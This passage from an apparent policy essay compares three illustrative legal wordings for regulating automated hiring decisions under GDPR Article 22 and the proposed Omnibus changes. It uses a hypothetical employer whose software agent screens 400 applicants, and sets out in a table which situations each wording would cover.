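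In the hiring example, the Commission's version could matter more than a new definition. At present, the employer can hardly call automation necessary when a recruiter could read all 400 applications. Under the Commission's version, the fact that a recruiter could read them would no longer count against the employer. The employer clearly has to make some selection before it can offer anyone a contract, so it could admit that the refusals were automated and offer a human review to anyone who objects. Applicants would probably get a more honest account of what happened, but nobody would read their applications before the system refused them.

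#### Access to the evidence

Another part of the package may affect applicants as much as the changes to Article 22. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse a person's request for their own data if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. EDRi objected that people use this right to uncover discrimination and unlawful profiling. Under the Commission's proposal, a controller could have refused a woman who asked for the agent's summary to prepare a discrimination claim.

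The Council's May draft is narrower and requires the controller to demonstrate abusive intent. It would also exempt some businesses from telling people how their data is used, but Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* notes that this exemption does not cover employment. An employer would still have to tell applicants about the agent.

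### Three possible wordings

The arguments above are easier to judge with actual text. The three wordings below are illustrations, each based on a different idea of what the law should look for. The first keeps a replacement test but ties it to the individual:

> A decision about a person is automated unless, before it takes effect, someone able to change it has considered that person's own information as well as the system's output.

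This test clearly covers the 380 refusals, because nobody opened those files. It also covers a recruiter who reads a summary of every applicant but no CVs. Because it applies to each person separately, it removes the employer's best argument, that choosing 20 people was one comparative decision.

The rule mistakenly covers the 20 invitations, because the recruiter read only summaries of those people too. It would also apply if the employer cancelled the vacancy and used software to notify all 400 applicants. Limiting the rule to adverse decisions that evaluate a person would fix both problems. The rule would still not cover a recruiter who opens every CV and follows the ranking anyway, which is its main omission.

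The second wording is an influence test that avoids the word "output" and any threshold of importance:

> These duties apply when software excludes people, ranks them or selects information about them, and someone uses the result in a decision about a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit.

It covers the filter, the ranking and the recruiter who follows the ranking after reading everything. It also covers the purely factual summary that leaves out the warehouse manager's most relevant job, though Colorado's act probably does not cover that summary.

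The influence test also covers much ordinary software. An alphabetical list ranks people, a spam filter can exclude an applicant, and a keyword search in a PDF selects information. Adding "by assessing them" would exclude the alphabetical list. But the employer could then argue that leaving a line out of a factual summary does not assess anyone, and it would again be unclear whether the test covers the summary. It is hard to write an influence test that includes harmful omissions but excludes a search box, because technically they can be the same operation.

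The third wording does not mention automation in its trigger:

> Anyone who refuses a person a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit must, on request, give the specific reasons, taken from a record made before the refusal, and state who or what assessed the application and which documents the assessor used.

All 380 applicants could use this, and the employer would have to disclose the rule against career breaks. The words "made before the refusal" are meant to stop the employer from asking a language model to supply a reason afterwards. The law would mistakenly cover the café owner with 12 CVs unless it exempted small employers.

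| Situation | Individual consideration | Software influence | Reasons for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent filters out 310 people and nobody opens their files | covered | covered | covered |
| The recruiter opens all 400 CVs and follows the ranking | not covered | covered | covered |
| A factual summary omits a relevant job and the recruiter reads only the summary | covered | covered | covered |
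| The employer cancels the vacancy and software informs everyone | covered by mistake | not covered | covered, but the reason is one sentence |
| The employer lists applicants alphabetically and reads every CV | not covered | covered by mistake | covered |
| A café owner reads 12 CVs without software | not covered | not covered | covered by mistake |
| An agent's search never finds a suitable person | not covered | arguable | not covered |

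A rule requiring reasons would not itself prohibit any decision. An employer willing to admit that it rejects people with career breaks could keep doing so, at least until someone challenged it. But a woman who received that reason in writing would have the beginning of an indirect discrimination claim, which she could hardly have built from a standard refusal letter.

The time required would depend on how many people ask. If a tenth of the 380 applicants asked and each answer took ten minutes, the employer would spend 6 hours and 20 minutes answering, half the time needed to look at all 380 files for two minutes each. The individual test would take longer, but someone could notice a mistake before the applicant gets the letter.

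The individual test might also be the easiest to introduce. UK ministers can already make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and European data protection authorities could put most of the test into guidance on "solely" without waiting for the Omnibus. A general duty to give reasons for refusing someone a job would usually need a new statute.
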